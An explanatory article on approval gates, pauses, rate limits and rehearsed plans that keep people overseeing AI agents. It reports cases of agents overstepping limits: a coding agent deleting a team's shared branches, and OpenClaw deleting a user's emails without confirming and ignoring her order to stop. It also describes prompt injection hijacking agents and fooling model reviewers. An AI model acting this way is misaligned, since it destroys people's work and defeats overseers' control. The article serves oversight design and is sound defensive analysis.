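# Slowing, gating and pausing AI agents to keep humans in the loop

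## What it means to slow, gate or pause an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools or a computer's screen and keyboard. An action here means one step with an effect outside the model, such as running a command, sending a message or clicking a button. A mistake that would give a chatbot's user a wrong answer may cause an agent's user to lose a file.

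*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who have to process many intermediate actions and outputs, which the agent generates faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Slowing, gating and pausing are ways to bring execution back to a pace at which a person can still influence it. They involve the person at different points and give that person different powers, so an argument for one often doesn't support another.

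### The agent's cycle

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent by the loop it runs. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. For instance, an agent filing travel expenses reads each receipt and submits the claim. It then sees that the expense system has flagged a hotel charge as over the limit, and asks whether it may look up the expense policy before trying again.

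*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same loop as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, updates its internal state hₜ, and chooses an action aₜ given the user's goal g and constraints c. The observation is partial, and it may be out of date by the time the agent acts, because windows change and other people keep working.

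In our running example, a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a programming project. Some exist only on a programmer's own machine, and others sit on a remote server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern to match the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the case as adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, which includes a real deletion of remote branches after the agent misread an instruction. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.) In the notation above, g is vague and c does not specify which copies the user meant, so the user may have wanted to delete only the local ones.

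Deleting the shared branches was overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Anthropic distinguishes overreach from an honest mistake about an action's scope, such as when an agent mistakes someone else's branch for its own. Dangerous actions can also come from prompt injection, where text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent, or from a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal. The command may be identical in all four cases, so a reviewer can stop it without diagnosing the cause. Approving a plan in advance gives less protection, because the agent can be hijacked after the approval.

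### Four places for a person

A person can enter the cycle before the task, before an action, during execution or afterwards.

- **Before the task**, the person reads and approves a plan. With the branches, the user could strike out the word "remote" before anything ran, provided the plan contained it.
- **Before an action**, the person decides at an approval gate, a point at which execution stops until a reviewer allows or refuses the next action. The delete command would wait, and the branches would survive for as long as the user gave no answer.
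- **During execution**, the person watches and can halt the agent or take over the keyboard. A user who noticed the agent listing branches on the shared server could stop it there, if they happened to be looking in the moment before the deletion.
- **Afterwards**, the person reads the record and repairs what they can. The user would find the deletion in the log and ask whether a colleague still had a copy of the lost branches.

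A permission prompt is the message that a gate shows, and the reviewer is whoever decides whether the action goes ahead. Reviewers are people unless the text says otherwise. An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. Escalation means sending an action to a human reviewer when the system does not decide it automatically.

The value of the last position depends on how reversible the action is. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect without unacceptable effort or expense. Few actions are entirely reversible or entirely irreversible. For example, a colleague with a copy can restore a deleted branch, but the user can't count on a colleague having one, and Anthropic treats the deletion as irreversible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the scale of harm, from 0 to 10, that Anthropic used to grade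 real sessions. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code, scores 10.

The form of an action, such as a click or a typed command, is a poor guide to its place on that scale. Chen and colleagues point out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, while a typed command is often easier to audit, even though it usually carries more direct power over files and networks. A gate that stopped every command and let every click through would often have the reviewer checking the wrong actions.

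### What slowing buys

Slowing an agent can give a person time to notice that something is wrong, time to understand what it is, and authority to refuse it. In practice, a person can have one of these without the others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Authority to refuse is a kind of causal power, so a stop button provides it only if the button works. Time to understand helps the overseer gain knowledge. Time to notice helps only a person who is still paying attention, which is part of self-control. The paper gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Changing an agent's speed cannot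 give the overseer fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk at all.

Besides the gate, four measures bring execution nearer to human pace.

Plan approval moves the decision to the start of the task. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out, and can still step in later. A developer can strengthen the plan by first rehearsing it in a copy or simulation of the environment. Where no copy exists, a world model, which predicts the result of an action without executing it, may be used instead.

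A rate limit is an enforced cap on how many actions an agent may take in a given time. A pause temporarily stops a running agent. A person may order the pause, or a rule may trigger it, for example when an agent tries to delete more than ten items. A staged rollout takes weeks rather than seconds. The developer or employer expands an agent's users, permissions or autonomy in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last.

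| Measure | Time to notice | Time to understand | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Yes, since execution waits | As long as the reviewer cares to take | Over the single action |
| Plan approval | Before the first action only | Yes, for the plan as written | Over the plan, but not over departures from it |
| Rate limit | Yes, if somebody is watching | Some, depending on the ceiling | None |
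| Pause | None, since a person or a rule must notice first | Yes, once the agent has halted | Over everything that has not yet run |
| Staged rollout | Between stages | Yes, from accumulated results | Over the next widening, but not over single actions |

An example with invented numbers shows why the last column matters. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, a task needs 300 actions, and a careful reader needs twenty seconds to check each one. Without controls, the agent finishes in ten minutes. A gate on every action extends that to nearly two hours, and a rate limit of three actions a minute extends it to an hour and forty minutes. The delays are similar, but the gate holds the deletion of the branches until the reader approves or rejects it, while the rate limit lets it run when its turn comes, whether or not anyone has read it. The rate limit therefore protects nothing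 unless the reader also has a stop button. If the gate covers only the six actions that could do lasting damage, it adds just two minutes, but the protection then depends on picking the right six.

Waiting can also make an approval out of date. Chen and colleagues warn that when an agent works by mouse and keyboard, even a short delay can mean that the state it acts on differs from the state it checked. A reviewer who takes five minutes to answer a prompt makes that delay longer. While the branch deletion waits, a colleague may push new work to one of the branches on the list, and the approval then covers something the user never saw. If a gate holds an action for long, the agent therefore needs to check the state again after the reviewer answers and before it acts.

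### In the loop and on the loop

People usually discuss slowing, gating and pausing agents under the phrase "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the system. An agent's user can end up with all three jobs in addition to the task they wanted help with.

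*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loop metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. For agents, the difference is whether execution waits for the reviewer or proceeds while the reviewer watches.

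An approval gate and a veto window differ most clearly in what happens when the person does nothing. If the user is at lunch when an agent proposes deleting code branches, an approval gate leaves the branches in place, while a thirty-second veto window lets the agent delete them. The two are adjacent on a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000. At level 5 the system acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, and the example supports them.

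The same person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another. In Claude's apps, a user can let the agent read their calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation. Someone who approves a plan is in the loop for the plan and on the loop while the agent carries it out. Disputes about whether a product "keeps a human in the loop" often go unresolved because nobody has said which process they mean.

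On-the-loop oversight can also happen at different times. A person may watch live, read the logs later, or set limits in advance. Someone who reads the logs on Friday can change how the agent behaves next week but cannot prevent a deletion that happened on Tuesday. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors reviewed records of students' chats with an AI, nonetheless predicts that delayed review will become common, because it scales better as agents grow more autonomous. If the agent's work sits in a queue and takes effect only after a weekly check, however, Baum and Laux count that check as real-time oversight with a delay, since the reviewer can still intervene. Limits set in advance, such as an agent's rate limit, suit events too fast for any person to react to. A driver cannot intervene during a car's emergency braking, for example, but can adjust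 the trigger distance beforehand.

Baum and Laux argue against ranking in-the-loop control above on-the-loop control, even though the person in the loop holds a stronger position. They define oversight as requiring someone who is prepared and able to monitor the process and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. A person who must approve every action but does so without examining it is rubber-stamping, and so is in the loop without providing oversight. An attentive person on the loop with a working stop button may give better protection, although they have to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part.

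### Misses, false alarms and tired reviewers

Any reviewer, human or automated, can miss a dangerous action by allowing it or raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops. Making a reviewer stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

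Because dangerous actions are rare, a count of approvals is weak evidence about either rate. Suppose five actions in a thousand are dangerous. A reviewer who approves all thousand is right 99.5% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is as consistent with careful review of mostly harmless actions as with users who have stopped reading. Telling the two apart requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

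The two errors also have different consequences. After a miss, someone has to undo the action if it is reversible, but a miss on the shared branches may destroy a colleague's unfinished work. A false alarm causes a delay and adds to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as permission prompts accumulate. Automation bias is a different weakness, a tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe people using the system's output as a substitute for seeking information themselves. Unlike fatigue, which builds over many prompts, automation bias can affect a reviewer's response to the first one. Both lead to rubber-stamping, but halving the number of prompts addresses only fatigue.

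### Four disputed questions

The main alternative to keeping agents at human pace is to have an automated reviewer handle routine approvals and refer only exceptions to a person. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, uses a classifier to check actions before they run. Supporters of the two approaches disagree on four questions.

1. Do human reviewers catch dangerous actions? If they mostly approve whatever appears, a gate costs time and stops little.
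2. Can fewer and clearer approval requests restore attention? If they can, poor reviewing is a fault of design and developers can mend it.
3. What does human pace cost, and will a company pay that cost while its competitors do not?
4. Does slowing help when the agent is more capable than its reviewer? Extra time is worth having only if a person who looks for longer can come to see what is wrong.

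## The case for human approval of each consequential action

The argument for requiring human approval before every consequential action begins with incomplete instructions. Someone who asks an agent to handle their email mentions only a fraction of what they want, so the agent has to guess the rest. Approval lets the user check that guess against what they had in mind before the agent acts.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how often a user's check on an agent's actions would matter. Operator was an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included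 an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The user can spot a wrong email address at a glance because they know whom they meant to write to, whereas even a much cleverer reviewer without that knowledge can only guess.

The user also bears the consequences. A person who might miss a dose of medicine has a reason to check the date, and users should decide how much risk to take with their own money or messages. This argument is weaker when the action could harm someone else. If the user in our running example approves the deletion of the shared branches, a colleague may lose the work on them.

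Requiring approval also makes a person answerable for each action. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports a complaint by Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, that technology companies escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm. That excuse is harder to use when a named person's approval is on record. But a company that gives a clerk four seconds and one line of text to review an action is only shifting the blame to the clerk. Reviewers can fairly be held responsible only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

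Finally, a person tends to make different mistakes from the model. Suppose an agent attempts a serious error in 5 tasks out of 100. A human reviewer who misses 40% of those errors lets 2 through. If a second copy of the same model reviews them instead and repeats the agent's misreading 90% of the time, 4 or 5 get through. Attackers can also exploit this overlap. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that hostile text in the material an agent reads could persuade a model that reads the same material to mark a request as low-risk.

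Some experimental evidence supports asking at the moment of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach. One group had to approve or reject each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Asking about each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the standing rules did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Even the people who wrote rules mostly wanted to decide later, choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules.

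However, in the same results, automated review beat the standing rules by 14.5 points, so the people who approved each action did only about 5.6 points better than the model. Judging by the study's counts, they also let through roughly four in ten of the actions they should have stopped.

### How a gate works

The deletion of the shared branches would pass through a well-built gate in six steps.

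1. The agent proposes an action in structured form, as the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is a delete command, and the arguments are the shared server and a pattern that matches the old branches.
2. A rule classifies the proposal. Deleting something on a shared server falls into a class that needs approval.
3. The software suspends execution and saves the state of the task.
4. The reviewer sees the exact arguments, including the word "remote" and the list of branches that the pattern matches.
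5. The reviewer approves or refuses, and the software records the decision.
6. After an approval, the software runs the command with the arguments that the reviewer saw. If the agent wants to change any of them, it has to make a new proposal.

AWS recommends classifying actions by combining their fixed properties, such as type and target, with signals about the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. AWS says a model may suggest a classification, but rule-based code should check it and make the final decision, because hostile text could mislead the model.

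A reviewer may take days to answer, which makes suspending an agent harder. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a gate that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. In Cloudflare's system for agents that write programs, the program restarts from the beginning after approval. The system takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them, then executes the approved call and continues. Without the log, a program that had sent three emails before reaching the gate would send them again.

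Reviewers need to see an action's exact arguments because the agent's own description may mislead them. "Tidying up stale branches" is a fair summary of both the harmless deletion and the harmful one. The risk is greater if the agent has been hijacked. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who found hundreds of OpenClaw agents with their control pages exposed to the internet, warned that an intruder could alter responses before the user saw them (Krebs on Security, 2026). The gate should therefore build its prompt from the call it is about to run. Reviewers also need context, and AWS suggests showing them the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the likely consequences. They should treat that reasoning as the agent's claim about the action, since the gate can guarantee only the call itself.

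An approval gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In Cloudflare's example, an expense request triggers a reminder after 4 hours, goes to a manager after 24 hours and expires after 7 days. AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Executing unanswered requests would turn the gate into a veto window, where actions go ahead unless someone objects.

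The record of each review should include the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of the request and response. The times help to assign blame and to spot careless reviews, since an approval given two seconds after a long request suggests that nobody read it. For sensitive operations, Cloudflare provides example code that requires several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same person.

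### The agent that was told to confirm

An instruction to ask first can look like an approval gate as long as the agent follows it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, manage her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked on a test inbox for weeks. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without asking.

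Yue messaged the agent to stop, but it carried on. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote of the computer running the agent, in a post that Ahmed quotes. Accounts differ on the damage. Crawford told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. All the accounts rely on Yue's own report.

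According to the database, she blamed context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task runs long, the agent's software replaces earlier material with a shorter version. The shorter version left out the instruction to confirm. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake", but an expert could easily make it, because a small test inbox may never produce enough text to trigger compaction, and the safeguard then first fails on the large job, where it matters most.

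Both of Yue's controls were text instructions to the model. The instruction to confirm disappeared from its context, and the instruction to stop had no effect while the deletions ran. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction. As Yan puts it, an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A gate between OpenClaw and the mail server would have held each delete request for approval, even after the instruction to confirm was gone from the model's context.

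Such a gate covers only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also holds the mailbox password and can run its own commands, it can delete the messages without going through the gate. The gate should therefore hold the password, and the agent should have no access to the gate's settings. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, similarly recommends that kill switches run on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with.

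### Confirmations in commercial products

OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This safeguard was stronger than Yue's instruction but weaker than an enforced gate. On 607 test tasks in 20 risk categories, Operator asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent taking ten such actions would have a 57% chance of skipping at least one confirmation, if omissions were independent.

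The model also had written instructions, a passage of which the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted and Willison (2025) published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The passage told the model to seek confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, including deletions and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. When OpenAI later moved Operator to its o3 model, it again used training data to teach the model when to confirm. Training is more durable than an instruction in a chat because compaction cannot remove it, but the model still decided whether to stop.

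OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. That figure is generous, because if users saw a confirmation for 92% of the dangerous actions, they would have had to catch about 98% of the errors they were shown to reduce the risk that much. The 92% measures how often the model asked for confirmation, not how closely users paid attention.

On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator's watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ensured that the user was present, but not that they were paying attention. OpenAI says the o3 version also had a monitor that inspected the current screenshot and paused execution if it detected a possible prompt injection. For some tasks, including bank transactions, OpenAI judged that even supervised use was too risky and trained the model to decline. In a synthetic test, the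 model declined 94% of such tasks.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that in July 2025 the company combined Operator's browser with its research tool and a limited command line. The new product, ChatGPT agent, kept both confirmations and watch mode. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of deployed agents, users can pause or stop it at any time, but in some cases it carries on if they don't answer a request for feedback. OpenAI has since marked its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) as outdated and directs readers to newer products. Operator's 92% therefore comes from an early generation of these agents.

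Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, lets developers choose which actions need a user's approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an assistant that books time off for employees. The assistant checks leave balances automatically, but booking leave changes a database, so the developer can require the employee to review the request and confirm or reject it. An employee who mistyped a date, or who only wanted to know whether the leave was possible, can then reject the request before anything is booked.

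Bedrock's alternative, return of control, passes the prepared call to the application instead of executing it. The employee can then edit the request, for instance if the leave starts on a Sunday, and the application submits the corrected version. Human approval doesn't replace ordinary validation of the final request, however. An employee with five days of leave might ask for three, pass the agent's check, and then change the number to 100. AWS points out that the application has to catch this itself, because the agent checked the original request.

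### Choosing which actions to gate

Requiring human approval for every action would remove the need to judge which ones are risky, but approvals would soon fill the reviewer's day. AWS lists this approach as a mistake because it causes fatigue and rubber-stamping. Requiring approval for only some actions means having a rule for choosing which ones.

| Rule | What stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
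| Every action | Opening a calendar as well as emptying it | Prompts outnumber what anyone can read |
| Category | All payments, messages or deletions | A scratch file gets the same treatment as a customer database |
| Value at risk | Purchases above a set sum | Many small purchases can slip under the limit |
| Irreversibility | Anything that nobody can cheaply undo | The software may not know whether a copy exists |

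Categories are popular because both people and software can apply them. Yan's experiment with standing rules used four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fit none of these and ran automatically. Sorting tools into categories is also error-prone. Yan separately tested a model on 100 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and it agreed with human annotators about a tool's main action 90% of the time. The model judged each tool by its description, without seeing the arguments of a particular call, so it could not have distinguished a local deletion from a shared one if the same tool performed both.

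Value at risk works well for money if the software keeps a running total. It helps little with a private message or a colleague's unfinished code, which have no obvious price.

Irreversibility is the criterion closest to the purpose of an approval gate, since a person can fix a reversible mistake afterwards. But many easily reversible actions can together cause a lasting problem. Two of Operator's five most serious errors involved removing email labels in bulk. A user can put back one label in seconds but may be unable to restore hundreds without remembering which messages had them.

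The rules work best together. OpenAI sorted Operator's actions by both the severity of the harm and the ease of reversing it. As a baseline, AWS suggests letting agents read freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. A count of recent actions can then catch the bulk cases. Under this scheme, the agent could list the branches without asking but would need approval before deleting any from the shared server.

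Many products also let a reviewer approve a type of action once and skip later prompts. AWS accepts this for routine work if the approval covers a specific command, form of argument or resource, and someone can audit and revoke it. A user might grant standing permission to delete local branches already merged into the main project. Permission to delete any branch would remove the approval requirement from the one action in the example that needed it.

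### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act defines high risk largely by what a system is used for, so an agent that screens job applicants will usually qualify, while one that cleans up a programmer's Git branches will not.

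Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still succumb to it.

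None of this amounts to a general duty to approve each action. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person on the loop with a working switch may be enough. The Act does require approval for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

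### Agreement on the design, doubts about the load

Developers have adopted structured approval without waiting for laws to require it. In May 2026 Singapore organised a scientific exchange on AI safety. Its conclusions, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report that major platforms had independently arrived at much the same design. The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Besides OpenAI's and Amazon's products, the conclusions cite LangChain, whose software lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. The similarity of these designs shows that such gates are practical to build. It is weaker evidence that they prevent harm, and some of the contributors work for companies whose products are cited as examples.

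The same contributors argue that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve every one. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both warned American standards officials about approval fatigue, and Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the approval process, either by wearing reviewers down with requests or by giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary. Anthropic's usage data are a little more encouraging. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

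The Singapore contributors' preferred response is graduated autonomy, in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. People would still review plans, and the agent would flag irreversible actions and its own uncertainty. A high approval rate is not evidence of reliability, so whoever relaxes the approval requirements will need evidence from outside the approval log.

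## The case for approving a rehearsed plan

At an approval gate, a reviewer judges one action at a time. Supporters of plan approval would rather have the reviewer make a single decision about the whole task before anything has run. In the earlier invented example, a careful reader needs an hour and forty minutes to check 300 actions at twenty seconds each. Reviewing a written plan for ten minutes would take a tenth of that time, while giving the one decision thirty times as long as each action got.

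The reviewer can also see how the steps fit together. Deleting a folder is sensible if an earlier step copied it elsewhere and disastrous if not, but a reviewer who sees only the delete command can't tell whether it was copied. Steps that are each permitted can also add up to a forbidden result (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades a computer's built-in copy of the Python programming language so that a project will run. The upgrade looks like a repair, but other services on the machine need the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the whole system. A reviewer with the full plan could ask why the agent doesn't install a separate copy of Python for the project.

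Users also see the plan at a good time to correct it. They have just described the task, so they still remember what they wanted. No work depends on the plan's steps yet, so they can remove a bad one by deleting a line.

A plan alone, though, lists only what the agent intends to do, so the reviewer has to work out what would happen. A rehearsal reduces that work by showing effects instead of commands. Few people can tell which files a file-matching pattern covers, but most can spot a file they still need in a list of names.

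### What the rejection rate shows

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of single permission prompts. Users who reject plans this often are probably reading them, which supports the claim that plans get more attention than single prompts.

The 39% rejection rate is much weaker evidence that users catch danger. Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections, and many may be matters of taste. A programmer may dislike the library the plan relies on, want more tests, or think the plan does too much. A rough calculation suggests that such reasons account for most rejections. If, as before, five actions in a thousand are dangerous, and a typical plan covers 30 actions, about 14% of plans would contain a dangerous action. Reviewers who caught every dangerous action and objected to nothing else would therefore reject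 14% of plans, not 39%.

Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because it starts a conversation about a better plan, while a refusal interrupts work in progress and may be one of many that hour. Users may also ask for plans mainly on tasks they expect to be tricky. For both reasons, they would probably reject more plans than commands even if they paid equal attention to each. A direct test of safety would be to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many reviewers remove it.

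Deciding early might even make people less careful later. Yan looked at how often people approved the experiment's seven overreaching actions during the simulated day. People who had written standing rules beforehand approved an estimated 67% of the ones they saw, compared with 40% among people who had decided on every action as it came. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first group saw only the actions that their own rules had marked "ask". Standing rules also differ from plans, though a user who has approved a plan may likewise feel that they have finished deciding.

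### Three ways to rehearse a deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear last year's drafts out of a team's shared folder. The agent plans to delete every file from that year with "draft" in its name. It can rehearse the deletion in three ways, from most to least faithful.

In a dry run, the real tool does everything except make the final change. The delete tool applies the pattern to the real folder and lists 214 files without removing any. The user notices "overdraft-policy" on the list, a current document that matches only because of its spelling, and excludes it. Git, the program that manages code branches, has a similar option, so the user in the running example could have seen the list of shared branches before losing them. A dry run is accurate because it uses the same code to examine the same files, but it shows only the tool's direct effect. The user takes "report-draft-template",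 which is also listed, for an old draft and leaves it on the list for deletion.

The agent carries out the plan in a sandbox, a separate environment where changes can't reach the real system. It copies the folder and the team's reporting program there, deletes the 213 remaining files from the copy and runs the monthly report. The report fails because it needs the template. The user learns of a consequence that the list didn't show, but somebody had to build the copy and think of running the report.

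The agent can instead use a world model. A language model acting as one might read the list of files and the delete command, and predict that the folder will shrink and the monthly report may lose its template. This doesn't require a copy of the reporting program, and the same model can make predictions about a calendar or a website. But the prediction may be wrong, for example if the model assumes that deleted files go to a recycle bin when this drive has none. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, judge world models to be more flexible but less reliable than traditional simulations such as virtual machines, which are complete computers run in software.

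The most faithful method therefore isn't always the most informative. The dry run was right about every file, but only the less faithful methods could have revealed the broken report. A careful developer might use a dry run to establish the exact list of files, then a sandbox to look for side effects, and keep the world model for systems that nobody can copy.

### How a world model checks an action

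*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, distinguishes two uses for them. As a simulator, a world model helps the agent choose among possible actions. As a verifier, it checks an action the agent has already proposed.

1. Given a goal g and the current observation oₜ, the agent proposes m candidate actions, a₁ to aₘ.
2. For each candidate aⱼ, the world model predicts the next observation, then a likely next action and its result, and so on for k steps. This produces an imagined trajectory τⱼ.
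3. A scoring function rates each trajectory, r(aⱼ) = R(τⱼ, g).
4. If the best score reaches a threshold θ, the agent executes that action. If not, it revises its candidates and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, it escalates to a person.

For the drafts, the agent might propose deleting the files (a₁) or moving them to an archive (a₂). With k = 1, the world model predicts only that the folder will be tidy, and deletion scores well because it also frees space. With k = 3, the prediction can extend to the next monthly report, which fails after deletion because the template is gone. Archiving passes if the reporting program also looks in the archive. If neither option passes, the agent has to find a third or ask.

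Predicting further ahead is risky because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors compound. Li and colleagues report that trained text world models predict single steps almost perfectly in simple, structured environments but do much worse in open-ended ones. They also describe a test on simulated organisations in which language models often failed to predict side effects that spread from one system to another. The broken report is a small example of such a side effect.

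The scoring function above also contains only the goal g, so it rewards actions that get the task done. To count harm, it needs the constraints c as well, such as a rule against breaking other people's programs. Most experiments have measured only whether the agent finished its task, so they don't show whether it avoided harm.

### Evidence that rehearsal helps agents finish tasks

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) first tested how far ahead language models could predict. Given two possible next screens, three models picked the real one 77 to 86% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When the models had to write out a full procedure, only 50 to 65% of their procedures matched the software's documentation. With a relevant tutorial to consult, 85 to 95% matched.

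R-WoM applies this finding by retrieving tutorials before it simulates. It then ranks the simulated trajectories against each other, because scoring them separately often fails to distinguish between plausible options. Mei and colleagues tested it on 87 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 113 web tasks from WebArena, all chosen because tutorials existed for them. The largest relative gains over the next-best method were 23.4% on OSWorld and 16.3% on WebArena. The OSWorld gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose success rate rose from 31.2% to 38.5%. Gains peaked at about three simulated steps, while an earlier method without tutorials got worse beyond two.

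Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, built an agent that simulates one step ahead. A judge model scores each predicted outcome 0, 0.5 or 1 for apparent failure, partial success or success. If every score falls below the threshold, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. The success rate rose from 22.7% to 24.5% on 233 tasks in one web benchmark, and from 14.7% to 16.0% on 300 tasks in another. Each gain is about four tasks, which could be chance. When Shen and colleagues added their components one at a time on a set of 56 tasks, the revision loop raised successes from 18 to 19.

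This agent also differs from the procedure above in that it executes the highest-scoring action even when none passes. That makes sense for a benchmark, where an unfinished task counts as a failure, but it removes the protection when the reviewer most needs it. If both ways of clearing the drafts scored badly, the agent would still pick one.

A perfect simulation doesn't guarantee improvement either. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models consult an exact clone of the environment while they solved grid puzzles, navigated rooms and controlled a robot arm. Although the simulator's predictions were accurate, six of the nine models did worse on average with access to it, one did the same, and two improved by a point or two. Llama 4 Maverick consulted the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell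 from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 consulted it in about a fifth of tasks and went from 47% to 48%. Performance fell further when the models were forced to simulate.

The models often kept replanning without acting, or used the simulator only to confirm their first guess. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents propose several hypotheses and simulate each. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the result still weakens the case for letting agents decide when to rehearse. When a person has to approve the plan, the developer can instead decide which steps the agent must rehearse and send that person the results.

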